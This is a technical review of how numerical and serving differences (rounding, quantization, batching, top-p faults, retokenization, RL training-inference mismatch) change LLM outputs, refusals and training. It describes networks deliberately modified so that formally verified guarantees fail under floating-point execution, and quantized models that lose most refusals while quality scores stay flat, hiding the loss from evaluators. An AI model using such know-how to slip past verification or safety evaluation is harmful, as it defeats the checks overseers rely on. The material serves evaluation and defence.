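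Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, studied how much a rare event's probability changes, relative to its size, when a statistical model's parameters change slightly. The standard limit on that relative change grows with one over the square root of the event's probability. This factor is about 1,000 for a one-in-a-million event, even though the true relative change is usually moderate. Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, explain that KL divergence gives only the mean of the logarithm of the ratio between two distributions, while rare events also depend on how often that ratio is extreme.

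A limit on the ratio itself solves the problem. If no output is more than r times as probable under Q as under P, then

Q(F) ≤ r × P(F)

If the largest ratio, r, is 1.1, a failure rate of one in a million can rise to at most 1.1 in a million. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) places this limit in a family of measures called Rényi divergences, each with an order α. Order 1 is the KL divergence, and order infinity is the logarithm of r. Higher orders give more weight to extreme ratios, so the divergence between the same two distributions never decreases as the order increases.

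The orders in between give intermediate protection. A result in *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017), a paper on protecting personal data, limits the probability of any event for orders above 1:

Q(F) ≤ (exp(D_α(Q‖P)) × P(F))^((α − 1)/α)

Suppose P(F) is one in a million and the divergence D_α is 0.1. Then Q(F) could be as high as about 1,000 in a million if the order α is 2, about four in a million if α is 10, and 1.1 in a million if α is infinity.

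Small differences between two systems' token probabilities can become large over a long answer because the ratios multiply. If each token can be at most 1.0001 times as probable in one system as in the other, an answer of 1,000 tokens can be at most 1.11 times as probable. If the limit for each token is 1.01, the limit for the whole answer is about 21,000.

The limit disappears if a serving fault allows a token that was impossible during evaluation. With a top-p setting of 0.9, the evaluated configuration in the "Paris" example can never produce "located". If the serving software ignores that setting, "located" appears about 4% of the time. The ratio of 4% to zero is infinite, and so is every Rényi divergence of Q from P of order 1 or above.

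Yet the usual comparison, which uses texts generated by the evaluated configuration, would barely detect the fault. "Located" never appears in those texts, so the evaluator sees only that the other tokens are about 4% less probable under the deployed configuration, a divergence KL(P‖Q) of 0.04 nats. If the deployed configuration generates the texts instead, the evaluator will find the fault the first time "located" appears, because the evaluated configuration gives it a probability of zero. A careful comparison therefore uses texts from both configurations.

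But harmless changes can also produce an infinite ratio. A rounding error can push a harmless token across the top-p threshold, raising its probability from zero, and under greedy decoding any change of token raises the new text's probability from 0 to 1.

### Testing both configurations on the same prompts

All these limits describe worst cases. The failure rate reaches the limit only if all the shifted probability goes to failures, and ordinary rounding, which mostly swaps one acceptable word for another, has no known tendency to increase failures. Worst-case formulas can also produce absurdly large figures. Li and colleagues calculate a classical limit on the error of an estimate used in reinforcement learning. For 4,096 tokens with at most 0.0001 nats at each, the limit is 1,677, although the reward can't exceed 1, so such a figure is no evidence that training fails.

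The objection is reasonable for ordinary rounding, but it doesn't cover a lost top-p setting or an extra token in the prompt, which can push many answers in the same direction. Developers can't tell from the formulas which situation they are in, but they can find out with a paired test, which runs the same items under both configurations and compares the results item by item. An item whose label changes, for example from refused to complied, is a flip. Items that keep their label add nothing to the difference between the two failure rates, so that difference can't exceed the share of items that flip.

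The number of items determines how small an effect the test can find. If the flip rate is f, the chance of seeing at least one flip among n items is

1 − (1 − f)^n

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, estimated a flip rate of about 0.16% for three small models when the batch conditions changed. At that rate, a test needs about 1,900 items for a 95% chance of seeing at least one flip. It would need about 300 items if the rate were 1%, and about 30,000 if it were 0.01%.

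The same formula applies when nothing flips. Zero flips among 1,900 items means, with 95% confidence, that the flip rate is below about 0.16%. Suppose the evaluated configuration also had no failures in 3,000 trials, so that its failure rate is below 0.1%, again with 95% confidence. The deployed configuration's failure rate is then below about 0.26%. Each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined confidence is at least 90%. This limit is much tighter than the 1.1% from Pinsker's inequality, and calculating it requires no access to the model's probabilities. It is most useful when the original trials took a lot of work, for instance because experts spent days trying to provoke a failure, and repeating them all on the deployed configuration would be impractical.

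A paired test also needs far fewer prompts. Suppose changing the configuration raises the failure rate from 1% to 1.16%. If each configuration were tested on a separate set of prompts, a developer would need roughly 65,000 prompts in each set for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. The sets would have to be that large mostly to average out the differences between their prompts, which a paired test avoids by using the same prompts for both configurations.

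A single flip shows that the configuration can affect a label, but not that the change makes the model less safe overall. If flips were equally likely in both directions, six flips would all go the same way about 3% of the time, and five would do so about 6% of the time. At least six flips are therefore needed to show a direction at the 5% level. At a flip rate of 0.16%, a developer would need to test about 3,750 items to expect six flips.

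Small tests can also be falsely reassuring. In a separate experiment on whether the other requests in a batch affect refusals, Kadadekar found no overall effect, but the test could reliably detect only changes of 4.7 percentage points or more. The result rules out a large effect, but the true effect could still be many times larger than 0.16%.

If the engine samples its answers at random, the same configuration will sometimes give different answers to the same item, so the developer has to run one configuration twice and subtract that background rate. The items must also resemble real use. Deliberately picking borderline requests produces more flips, which helps to find a problem, but the resulting rate won't describe ordinary traffic. For failures that occur once in a million conversations, a paired test would need about three million items for a 95% chance of seeing one, which is too expensive.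 Developers have to find and remove the differences between the configurations instead.

### Proofs about networks have the same gap

A proof that a network never fails would eliminate sampling error. Programs called verifiers attempt such proofs for limited properties, mostly in small networks. A typical property is robustness, which means that an image classifier keeps the same label under any change to the pixels smaller than a set size. But most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, whereas the deployed network rounds its results.

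Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested a verifier called MIPVerify on two small image classifiers. They ran each classifier on five implementations of the same mathematical operation, all included in PyTorch, and looked for altered images that broke a guarantee the verifier had given. They succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, ranging from 8 of 64 for one GPU implementation to 32 of 64 for another that was faster and had larger rounding errors. They had adjusted the brightness of the images until the guarantees only just held, so the rate for ordinary images would be much lower.

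More careful arithmetic in the verifier doesn't solve the problem. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness, where a verifier's guarantees hold for the network in exact arithmetic, from practical soundness, where they hold for the network that actually runs. They tested eight verifiers in ten setups on networks they had modified to react to number formats or the order of additions. None of the verifiers was practically sound. One of the modified networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic, with the same weights.

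False guarantees are much rarer for networks without such modifications. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested three normally trained image classifiers with a verifier that had been proved correct for exact arithmetic. At the usual size of image alteration, a search around the certified test images found no false guarantees. Murray then changed the weights of one network so that rounding errors grew about a million times larger, and modified the other two by similar means. Their accuracy dropped by less than two percentage points, but the search now found 24, 204 and 370 false guarantees. The verifier could not distinguish the altered networks from the originals because they were almost the same in exact arithmetic.

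As with language models, ordinary rounding is mostly harmless, but a guarantee that ignores it doesn't cover the exceptions. Murray's method includes rounding in the proof. It calculates how far rounding could move the network's outputs for any permitted alteration of an image, and certifies the image only if its label would stay the same under both the alteration and the rounding. It takes milliseconds per image and loses few valid guarantees on most of the networks tested, but it applies only to small networks with a simple structure, not to language models.

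Szász and colleagues expect that any practically sound verifier will need strong assumptions about the deployment environment, including the number format and the order of operations. *TorchLean* (2026) points out that engineers often export a PyTorch network to another format before verifying it, and that each conversion can change what the network computes. Jia and Rinard recommend that verifiers state which implementations their guarantees cover. A developer who switches to a faster engine could then see that the proof no longer applies.

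## What goes wrong when training and sampling use different software?

In reinforcement learning, a difference between two engines can change the model's weights as well as its outputs, because one engine generates text and another trains the model on it. If the two engines assign different probabilities to that text, training can stall or even undo what the model had already learned.

### One training step

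In reinforcement learning, a model's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to possible next tokens. At the start of each training step, the inference engine writes several answers to each problem in a batch. A program scores each answer, for instance with 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. GRPO, a common algorithm, then subtracts the problem's average score from each answer's score to get that answer's advantage. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct answers have an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25.

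The training engine runs the same answers through its own copy of the model and calculates the log-probability of every token. It then changes the weights to make tokens from the good answers more probable and tokens from the bad answers less probable. In the simplest algorithm, REINFORCE, the update is the average over all rollouts of

A × Σ_t ∇ ln π_train(y_t)

Here A is the answer's advantage, y_t is the token at position t, π_train(y_t) is its probability in the training engine, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The system then copies the new weights to the inference engine and starts the next step. A run repeats this hundreds or thousands of times.

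The formula gives the right direction on average only if the rollouts come from the same policy that the training engine calculates. Engineers call such training on-policy. With two engines, each token has a mismatch:

δ_t = ln π_train(y_t) − ln π_rollout(y_t)

If the inference engine gave a token a probability of 40% and the training engine gives it 30%, δ is about −0.29. Training is on-policy only if δ is zero at every token. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* tracked δ while training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. The average was small, but for some tokens δ came close to 1, so one engine's probability was about 2.7 times the other's. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found tokens that had a probability of 1 in the inference engine vLLM and 0 in the training engine FSDP. Training that looks on-policy is therefore off-policy, because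 the model learns from text generated by a slightly different model.

### How small errors build up

Developers routinely train models on answers written by people or by entirely different models, and this works well. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, explain why a much smaller difference between the model that writes the text and the model being trained can ruin reinforcement learning.

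Suppose the model has to choose between two tokens, A and B, and every answer receives the same reward of 1. Neither token is better, so training should not change the weights on average. If the training engine assigns each token a probability of 50%, the update for A's logit is +0.5 each time the inference engine samples A and −0.5 each time it samples B. These updates cancel if both tokens are sampled equally often. But if the inference engine samples A 60% of the time, the average update is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.1, and A becomes more probable even though its reward is the same as B's.

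Marek and Ryabinin call this unearned push "drift". It pulls the training engine's policy towards the inference engine's. The pull would end once the two policies matched if the inference engine's stayed fixed, but the system copies the new weights to that engine after each step. If the inference engine still gives A a probability ten points higher than the training engine does, it now produces A even more often, and the next step pushes further in the same direction. Subtracting the average score, as GRPO does, reduces drift but doesn't remove it, because some ways of starting an answer are still more likely than others to lead to a correct result.

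To test this explanation, Marek and Ryabinin added a fixed random error to the weights of the inference engine's copy of a small model. Training failed sooner with more error. One algorithm collapsed after about 160 steps with the smallest error, 80 with a larger one and 20 with the largest. They then subtracted the expected drift from every update, a correction they call score centering. With the largest error, only the runs that used this correction remained stable. This is good evidence that drift causes the collapse when the mismatch is severe. They chose a severe mismatch because ordinary differences take more training steps to have an effect than they could run.

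### The same training with and without a mismatch

A collapse in reinforcement learning can have many causes, such as a badly chosen setting or a reward that the model learns to exploit. To isolate the mismatch, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* introduces VeXact, an inference engine whose token probabilities are bitwise identical to those of FSDP. The paper compares two runs that train Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on mathematics problems with REINFORCE, one using rollouts from vLLM and the other using rollouts from VeXact. REINFORCE uses each batch for a single update and lacks the safeguards of more complicated algorithms, which could have hidden the effect. The paper reports the model's reward on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, measured every 20 steps.

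| Inference engine | Training reward | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, before the decline | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

With vLLM, the model improved at first but began to get worse after step 280, while with VeXact it kept improving. Since only the engine differed, the mismatch must have contributed to the failure. Qwen3-1.7B, which has no experts, was also much less stable with vLLM. The researchers later repeated a GRPO version of the comparison with other random seeds and with a Llama model, and training with VeXact remained stable each time. Nearly all of these tests used mathematics, though, and the largest model had 30 billion weights.

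Thinking Machines compared three runs with an 8-billion-weight Qwen model, also on mathematics. The first made no correction for the mismatch, and its reward collapsed after the training error jumped around step 318. The second corrected for the mismatch by reweighting the rollouts, the third used engines that matched exactly, and both trained smoothly. The divergence between the engines stayed near 0.001 in the second run, with occasional spikes, and at exactly 0 in the third. Training can therefore work despite some mismatch if the algorithm corrects for it.

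### Two ways to get the old probabilities

GRPO usually makes several updates from each batch of rollouts. After the first update, the weights are no longer the ones that wrote the text, so the algorithm compares each token's current probability with its old one:

r_t = π_current(y_t) / π_old(y_t)

The current probability always comes from the training engine. To prevent large jumps, the algorithm uses clipping, which stops rewarding a change once r has moved too far from 1, typically by about 20%.

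The training and inference engines can assign different probabilities to the same token, so the developer has to choose which engine supplies the old probability. In recomputation, the training engine calculates it from the finished text. In bypass, the inference engine passes on the probability it used when it sampled the token.

Suppose the inference engine gave a token a probability of 10% and the training engine gives it 20%. With recomputation, r starts at 20/20 = 1, as if the token turned up in 20% of the samples, when it turned up in 10%. The update therefore gives the token the wrong weight. With bypass, r starts at 20/10 = 2, before the model has learned anything from these samples. If the token belongs to a good answer, clipping cancels its update.

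A second problem with bypass is that, although it uses the correct old probability, the gradient still comes from the training engine. A weight change that raises a token's probability in that engine may not raise it in the inference engine. The VeXact researchers checked this over the first ten steps of training Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After an update, the probabilities of 17.3% of the tokens had moved in the wrong direction, for instance falling when the token came from a good answer. With VeXact, they all moved in the right direction. The test was short and counted tokens regardless of how far their probabilities moved, so it doesn't show how much learning was lost.

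In long GRPO runs with Qwen3-1.7B, recomputation and bypass both failed, while the training reward with VeXact stayed around 0.93. With recomputation, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 during the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to almost zero after about step 1,665. With bypass, it declined to about 0.4 and stayed there, without a large jump in the training error that could have warned an engineer.

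### Reweighting the rollouts

Importance sampling corrects for text that comes from the wrong distribution by multiplying each token's update by the training engine's probability divided by the sampling engine's. In the example with A and B, each A would be weighted by 50/60 = 0.83 and each B by 50/40 = 1.25. A would then contribute 0.6 × 0.83 = 0.5 and B would contribute 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.5, so the drift disappears.

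The difficulty is that rare tokens can have enormous ratios. A token with a probability of 1% in the inference engine and 30% in the training engine would count 30 times, and a few such tokens could dominate an update. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed truncated importance sampling, or TIS, which puts a cap C on the weight:

w_t = min(π_train(y_t) / π_rollout(y_t), C)

With C = 2, the token in this example gets a weight of only 2, so on average it contributes as if its probability were 2% instead of the 30% the training engine gives it. The cap makes updates steadier but brings back part of the error and some of the drift it causes.

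Another method, masked importance sampling, ignores any token or whole answer whose ratio exceeds the cap. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used it after four runs with Qwen3-14B-Base collapsed and the usual remedies failed, and they report that DeepSeek later used a version of their method for DeepSeek-V3.2. Unlike a single token's ratio, the ratio for a whole answer accounts for every token that led up to a given point. But it is the product of many token ratios, so it varies widely and slows learning.

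Tests of these corrections have given conflicting results. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, a workshop paper by Yao and colleagues, reports that TIS kept training stable even when the inference engine used 8-bit numbers. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that TIS only delayed the collapse, while masking whole answers prevented it. *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that, on another model, only TIS on single tokens prevented a collapse, and most other versions made it worse. The VeXact researchers combined TIS with the rejection of whole answers and came close to the results of their exact engine. They could tell which settings worked by comparing them with that engine, and they warn that developers without one choose the caps largely by trial and error.

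### Changing the number format

Qi and colleagues traced the mismatch to BF16. FP16 is eight times more precise, so differences between kernels produce much smaller rounding errors. When they switched a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion weights from BF16 to FP16, the mismatch on long answers became about 24 times smaller.

They then trained this model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound training algorithm should eventually get the model to solve nearly all of them. The best stable run in BF16, which masked whole answers, reached 95% on these problems and 34% on AIME 2024. A plain algorithm in FP16 reached 99% and 39%. Before this training, the model scored 29.9% on AIME 2024 in BF16 and 30.9% in FP16, so the benefit came from better training rather than from more precise arithmetic when answering.

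Using FP32 for the inference engine alone also prevented the collapse, but made inference almost three times slower. FP16 has a much narrower range than BF16, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that very large models may exceed that range. Zhang and colleagues report that changing the format did not prevent a collapse in their test.

Many developers want to use fewer bits per number to speed up reinforcement learning, because generating rollouts takes much of the time. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) describes the mismatch that arises when the inference engine uses FP8 and the training engine uses BF16. Larger mixture-of-experts models had a worse mismatch than smaller ones. Using FP8 in both engines removed the part of the mismatch caused by quantization.

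Low precision doesn't always cause trouble, however. Marek and Ryabinin trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with FP8 rollouts and no correction, and the run remained stable for 800 steps. When they also reduced the KV cache to FP4, the run collapsed within 200 steps. In the VeXact comparison, by contrast, a closely related model declined after 280 steps without any quantization. Answer length may be one reason for the difference, since the VeXact run allowed up to 20,480 tokens, while Marek and Ryabinin used short texts. They note that other teams also disagree about how severe the problem is, and suggest that a mild mismatch may need a longer run to do harm.

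### Replaying the choice of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, the training and inference engines often send the same token to different experts, so training adjusts experts that were not used to generate it. Ma and colleagues solved this with rollout routing replay (R3), which records the experts the inference engine used and reuses them in training.

Suppose a router selects two experts for each token. In the inference engine, expert 2 scores 3.00, expert 7 scores 2.01 and expert 5 scores 2.00, so experts 2 and 7 run. In the training engine, the last two scores are reversed and the router would select experts 2 and 5. With R3, the training engine uses experts 2 and 7 anyway. It still calculates how much each one counts from its own scores:

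g_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The sum covers only the recorded experts, so with scores of 3.00 and 2.00, expert 2 counts for 73% and expert 7 for 27%. These shares depend on the training engine's scores, so the router can continue to learn.

Replay reduced the divergence between the engines from 0.0015 to 0.00075 nats per token in Qwen3-30B-A3B, close to the 0.00064 that Ma and colleagues measured for Qwen3-8B, which has no experts. The table shows their results from runs of up to 180 steps with one update per batch. Each score is the best average over four sets of mathematics problems.

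| Method | Fine-tuned model: score | Collapse | Base model: score | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.2 | step 60 | 61.7 | step 105 |
| GRPO with TIS | 66.2 | step 105 | 69.2 | none |
| GRPO with R3 | 71.8 | none | 70.7 | none |
| GRPO with TIS and R3 | 70.1 | none | 69.2 | none |

Adding TIS to R3 didn't help, probably because little mismatch remained to correct. R3 also worked outside mathematics. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the model scored 38.6% with R3 and 31.8% without it, and the run without it collapsed after about 90 steps. Training with R3 took 3.45% longer.

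Other developers have since adopted the method. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes it as the most important change for stable reinforcement learning in a mixture-of-experts model. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which presents a training system, points out some limits. The system has to store one number per token, layer and selected expert, so a 32,000-token answer needs about 49 megabytes in a model with 48 layers and eight selected experts per layer. Replay does nothing for models without experts. It may also do little in asynchronous training, where the inference engine keeps generating text with older weights while the training engine updates the model, because this setup has many other sources of mismatch.

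Replay can also introduce an error, because it makes the training engine calculate gradients for a set of experts that its own router would not have selected. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) warns that this may bias the updates, and *Router Drift Control* (2026) analyses the bias by comparing gradients with and without replay. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of replay clearly outweighed the bias.

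### Text that changes on the way back

Some mismatches come from converting text back into tokens rather than from arithmetic. An inference engine produces token numbers, but many services return only the text. The training system must then convert the text back into tokens, and may get different ones. For example, a model might write "Paris" as two tokens, "Par" and "is", while the tokenizer converts the finished word into a single token. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* describes this problem in training agents, which typically reach the model through an interface that used to return only text.

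The training engine would then adjust the probability of the single token "Paris", which the model never sampled in this rollout. This mismatch exists whether the engine assigns that token a high or low probability. More precise numbers or identical kernels can't prevent it, because the two engines no longer receive the same input.

Chat templates cause further changes in long conversations, because an agent's system often rebuilds the whole conversation from a list of messages before each request. During rebuilding, templates may trim spaces or rearrange the model's reasoning, and the resulting tokens can depend on the surrounding messages (LMSYS, 2026). Some templates delete earlier reasoning when a new message arrives, so the training engine may process an action without the reasoning that led to it.

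The remedy is to save the original token numbers and never recompute them from the text. vLLM can now return them along with the text. *T1* (2026), which trains an agent to work in a computer terminal, follows this rule strictly so that only tokens the model sampled count towards an update. Prime Intellect, a company that builds training software, has made this method the default for conversations with several turns.

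### Is it really an optimisation problem?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the mismatch grows because of how training changes the weights, and is not just a fixed numerical error. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 mathematics problems, and the run collapsed around step 300. The mismatch and the size of the gradients rose at about the same time. Gradients should shrink as a model fits its training data, so the researchers took the rise as a sign that random noise had started to dominate. When they made the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, ten times smaller, the mismatch stayed low with the same engines and number formats.

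A low learning rate throughout would waste time early on, when training is going well. Zhang and colleagues therefore lower it only after answers suddenly get longer. In their runs, the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 within a few steps, around step 100. Errors accumulate over longer answers, and they prove an upper limit on the gradient error that grows with the square of the length, so tripling the length makes the limit nine times larger. They halve the learning rate at a fixed interval, equal to 1.8 times the step number at which the growth occurs, until it reaches a tenth of its original value. With this schedule, models with 4 and 8 billion weights trained stably and reached higher peak scores.

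The schedule did less well with FP8 rollouts, which make the mismatch larger. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used them to train two small Qwen3 models in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*. Lowering the learning rate raised the 4-billion-weight model's average on five mathematics tests from 64.4% to 65.7%, but its performance still fell sharply as training continued. This limits Zhang and colleagues' claim but doesn't refute it, because they had not used FP8 rollouts.

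The two explanations are compatible. Training remained stable when the VeXact researchers removed the mismatch without lowering the learning rate, and also when Zhang and colleagues lowered the learning rate without removing the mismatch. We'd expect both results if each update adds a little drift and the learning rate determines how much. But the title of *Beyond Precision* overstates the result in saying that simple scheduling "fixes" the mismatch. A lower learning rate slows the damage, but the engines still produce different results.

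### Measuring the divergence during training

Engineers can watch the mismatch grow while a run is in progress. A common measure takes r, the training engine's probability for a token divided by the inference engine's, and averages

r − 1 − ln r

over all tokens. The result estimates the KL divergence per token. Tokens on which the engines agree add nothing, and a token that is twice as probable in the training engine adds about 0.31. Ma and colleagues also counted the tokens whose probabilities differed by more than a factor of two. In one run that collapsed, their share exceeded 10% after 60 steps. With R3, it stayed below 0.01%.

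Swift's *training inference mismatch*, a page of documentation for a training library, lists further measures, including the effective sample size:

ESS = 1 / E[(w / E[w])²]

Here w is the importance weight of each sample and E is the average. If all the weights are equal, ESS is 1. If three samples have a weight of 0.5 and a fourth has 2.5, ESS is 0.57, so the four samples carry about as much information as 2.3 equally weighted ones.

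Such measures help only if they compare the two engines. In the recomputation run with Qwen3-1.7B, the estimated KL divergence looked normal for 700 steps while the reward was already falling. That estimate compared the training engine's new probabilities with its old ones, so it could not show a disagreement with vLLM. Even comparing the engines may not give much warning. Qi and colleagues saw the mismatch grow before each collapse, but Zhang and colleagues saw it rise only when the collapse began, so they used answer length as their signal.

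### When an improvement exists in only one engine

A correction such as TIS can keep training stable and still leave a problem for users because, as Qi and colleagues point out, the weights that work best in the training engine are not necessarily those that work best in the inference engine. They call this a deployment gap, although Pape and colleagues use the same term for differences between serving engines.

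Liang and colleagues write the change that users experience as a sum of three parts. J is the model's average reward, π its policy in the training engine and μ its policy in the inference engine:

J(μ_new) − J(μ_old) = [J(μ_new) − J(π_new)] + [J(π_new) − J(π_old)] + [J(π_old) − J(μ_old)]

Suppose a model solves 60% of problems in both the training engine and the inference engine. After an update, it solves 63% in the training engine but 59% in the inference engine. The update looks like a gain of three points in training, but it makes the deployed model one point worse. That one-point loss is the sum of the gap between the engines after the update (−4 points), the gain in the training engine (+3) and the gap between the engines before the update (0).

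Their method, MIPU, therefore tests each update before accepting it. It copies the new weights to the inference engine, generates answers to a separate set of problems and estimates the first of the three parts. If the estimate is too negative, MIPU restores the previous weights. Combined with TIS, this gave the 4-billion-weight model an average of 66.7%, and training remained stable to the end. The lead over the lower learning rate is only one point, so the stability is the more convincing result. Liang and colleagues also tried rejecting updates at random, and training still collapsed with 67.0% of updates rejected, whereas MIPU's test kept it stable while rejecting only 53.5%. The estimate is rough, though, and doesn't guarantee that every accepted update is an improvement.

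The same reasoning applies to safety training, although these experiments measured mathematics and programming, not refusals. If a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and confirms in the training engine that refusals have become more probable, users may still see a smaller improvement or none. Scores from rollouts are better evidence because an inference engine generated the rollouts. But that engine may have used FP8 or other settings chosen to speed up training, so it may also differ from the deployed configuration. Only a test of the deployed configuration can show whether users get the improvement.

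## Do quantization and batching change whether a model refuses?

Quantization and batching can both change whether a model refuses, but quantization can have a much larger effect. In tests on small open models, some 4-bit formats removed more than half of a model's refusals, while changing the batch size altered only one or two refusal decisions in a thousand. The effect of quantization varies widely between models and methods, so the number of bits alone doesn't predict it.

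### How quantization rounds the weights

Post-training quantization rounds a trained model's weights to a small set of levels. Suppose a 4-bit format can store whole numbers from −7 to 7, and a group contains the weights 0.31, −0.12, 0.04 and −0.70. The software divides the largest absolute value, 0.70, by 7 to get a scale of 0.1. It then divides each weight by the scale and rounds, which gives 3, −1, 0 and −7. When the model runs, the engine multiplies these numbers by 0.1 and gets 0.3, −0.1, 0 and −0.7.

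The largest weight determines how far apart the levels are. If the fourth weight were −2.8, the scale would be 0.4 and the group would become 0.4, 0, 0 and −2.8. The outlier would reduce two of the other three weights to zero. Giving each small group of weights its own scale limits this damage.

Open models commonly come in GGUF, GPTQ or AWQ versions. GGUF is the file format used by the engines llama.cpp and Ollama. GGUF versions range from about 8 bits per weight down to 2, and the number in a name such as Q5_K_M is the approximate number of bits. The software mostly rounds each block of weights separately, and many versions keep more bits for the layers most sensitive to rounding.

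GPTQ rounds weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to make up for the error so far. For example, rounding 0.34 and 0.22 separately gives 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 0.5 instead of 0.56. GPTQ rounds the first to 0.3, adds the lost 0.04 to the second, and rounds the resulting 0.26 to 0.3. If both weights receive the same input, the new total of 0.6 is closer to 0.56. GPTQ runs sample text through the model to measure which inputs tend to occur together.

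AWQ uses sample text to find which weights multiply large values, since those weights matter most. In the first group above, 0.04 rounds to zero. If that weight's input is usually about 10, rounding removes about 0.4 from the output. AWQ can multiply the weight by 2.5 before rounding and divide its input by 2.5 to keep the product the same. The weight becomes 0.1, which the format stores exactly, and the input becomes 4, so the output is the original 0.4.

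All these methods are designed to keep the model's calculations close to the original. None of them includes a test of whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

### Good quality scores, fewer refusals

Some developers test a quantized model's safety only if its quality has dropped. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined this shortcut using six open models with 1 to 7 billion weights. It compared 45 quantized versions of these models with six high-precision baselines.

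Each version answered 735 prompts that tested quality, including summaries, questions and programming tasks. Kadadekar scored the answers for coherence and compared them with reference answers, using BERTScore to estimate similarity in meaning and ROUGE-L to measure shared sequences of words. Another 468 prompts tested whether the model refused harmful requests, resisted jailbreaks, answered truthfully and avoided social bias.

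Kadadekar calls a version a "hidden danger" if its quality stayed within 2 percentage points of the baseline or improved, while its refusals fell by at least 10 points. Nine versions fit this definition, with refusals down by 12 to 68 points. A tenth narrowly fell outside it because its quality dropped by 2.12 points.

| Format | Versions tested | Hidden dangers | Rejected by Kadadekar | Largest change in refusals, as labelled by an AI judge |
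|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.6 points |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 points |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2.7 points |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8.2 points |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 3 | 16.4 points |
| AWQ (4-bit) | 5 | 3 | 4 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ (4-bit) | 6 | 4 | 5 | 51.4 points |

The GGUF versions with 5 or more bits did well. Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions were hidden dangers, which lost refusals but kept their quality. Another two, both made from Qwen2.5-1.5B, lost quality as well as refusals, so an ordinary quality test would have caught them.

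In the worst case, Llama 3.2 1B with GPTQ, refusals fell by 68 points while BERTScore rose by 8. Refusals fell less in larger models, by 21 to 23 points in the 3B Llama model with GPTQ and AWQ, and by 12 to 16 points in Mistral-7B.

No quality score reliably predicted safety across models. Kadadekar compared each quality measure with each safety measure, and in all 36 pairs the two moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others. For example, formats with a higher BERTScore had more refusals in three models and fewer in the other three.

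Some of the gap between formats may come from the software used to run them. The GGUF versions ran on llama.cpp through Ollama, while the AWQ and GPTQ versions used other software. Ollama's hidden start token and default repetition penalty have changed benchmark scores in other tests. Quantization is also unlikely to improve a model, so the 8-point rise in BERTScore may mean that something else changed too.

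The results also depend on how refusals are counted. Kadadekar used both an AI judge and a search for typical refusal phrases, and the two counts differed by 65 points for one version of Mistral-7B. The hidden danger in Q3_K_S format has a listed fall of 13.6 points, but the judge's labels show no change above 8.2 points in any Q3_K_S version. That case therefore depends on the counting method, but the falls of more than 50 points are too large for the method to explain.

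### Why internal measurements missed the problem

Kadadekar also looked for warning signs inside 17 of the models (the AWQ and GPTQ versions and their 16-bit originals). None of the four measurements he tried distinguished the dangerous versions from the others.

One of them used the "refusal direction", a pattern in a network's internal values that is linked to refusing. This pattern stayed almost the same in every quantized version, with a similarity above 0.97 (1 means identical), even where most refusals had disappeared. Uncertainty about the first token and the accuracy of the model's confidence were no more useful. The fourth measured quantization error in neurons that react differently to harmful and harmless prompts. Their error was 1.39 times that of other neurons, but this was equally true of safe and dangerous versions.

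A possible explanation is that a model can represent a request as dangerous and still comply with it. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure detection and compliance separately. They read which words the model's internal values point towards just before it begins its answer, and check whether safety-related words appear more often for dangerous prompts than for harmless ones that sound alarming. If the signal is strong but a quantized model complies anyway, quantization has damaged its response to danger rather than its detection of danger. This would fit Kadadekar's results, but nobody has shown that it happened in these models.

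The wording of refusals was a better warning sign. Dangerous versions tended to lose their stock opening phrases and refuse in longer, more varied ways. Kadadekar combined four such features into a score that flagged all ten versions whose danger was hidden or nearly hidden, and marked 23 of the 45 quantized versions as low risk. He tuned the score on the same versions, though, so it may work less well on others.

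### What other studies of quantized models found

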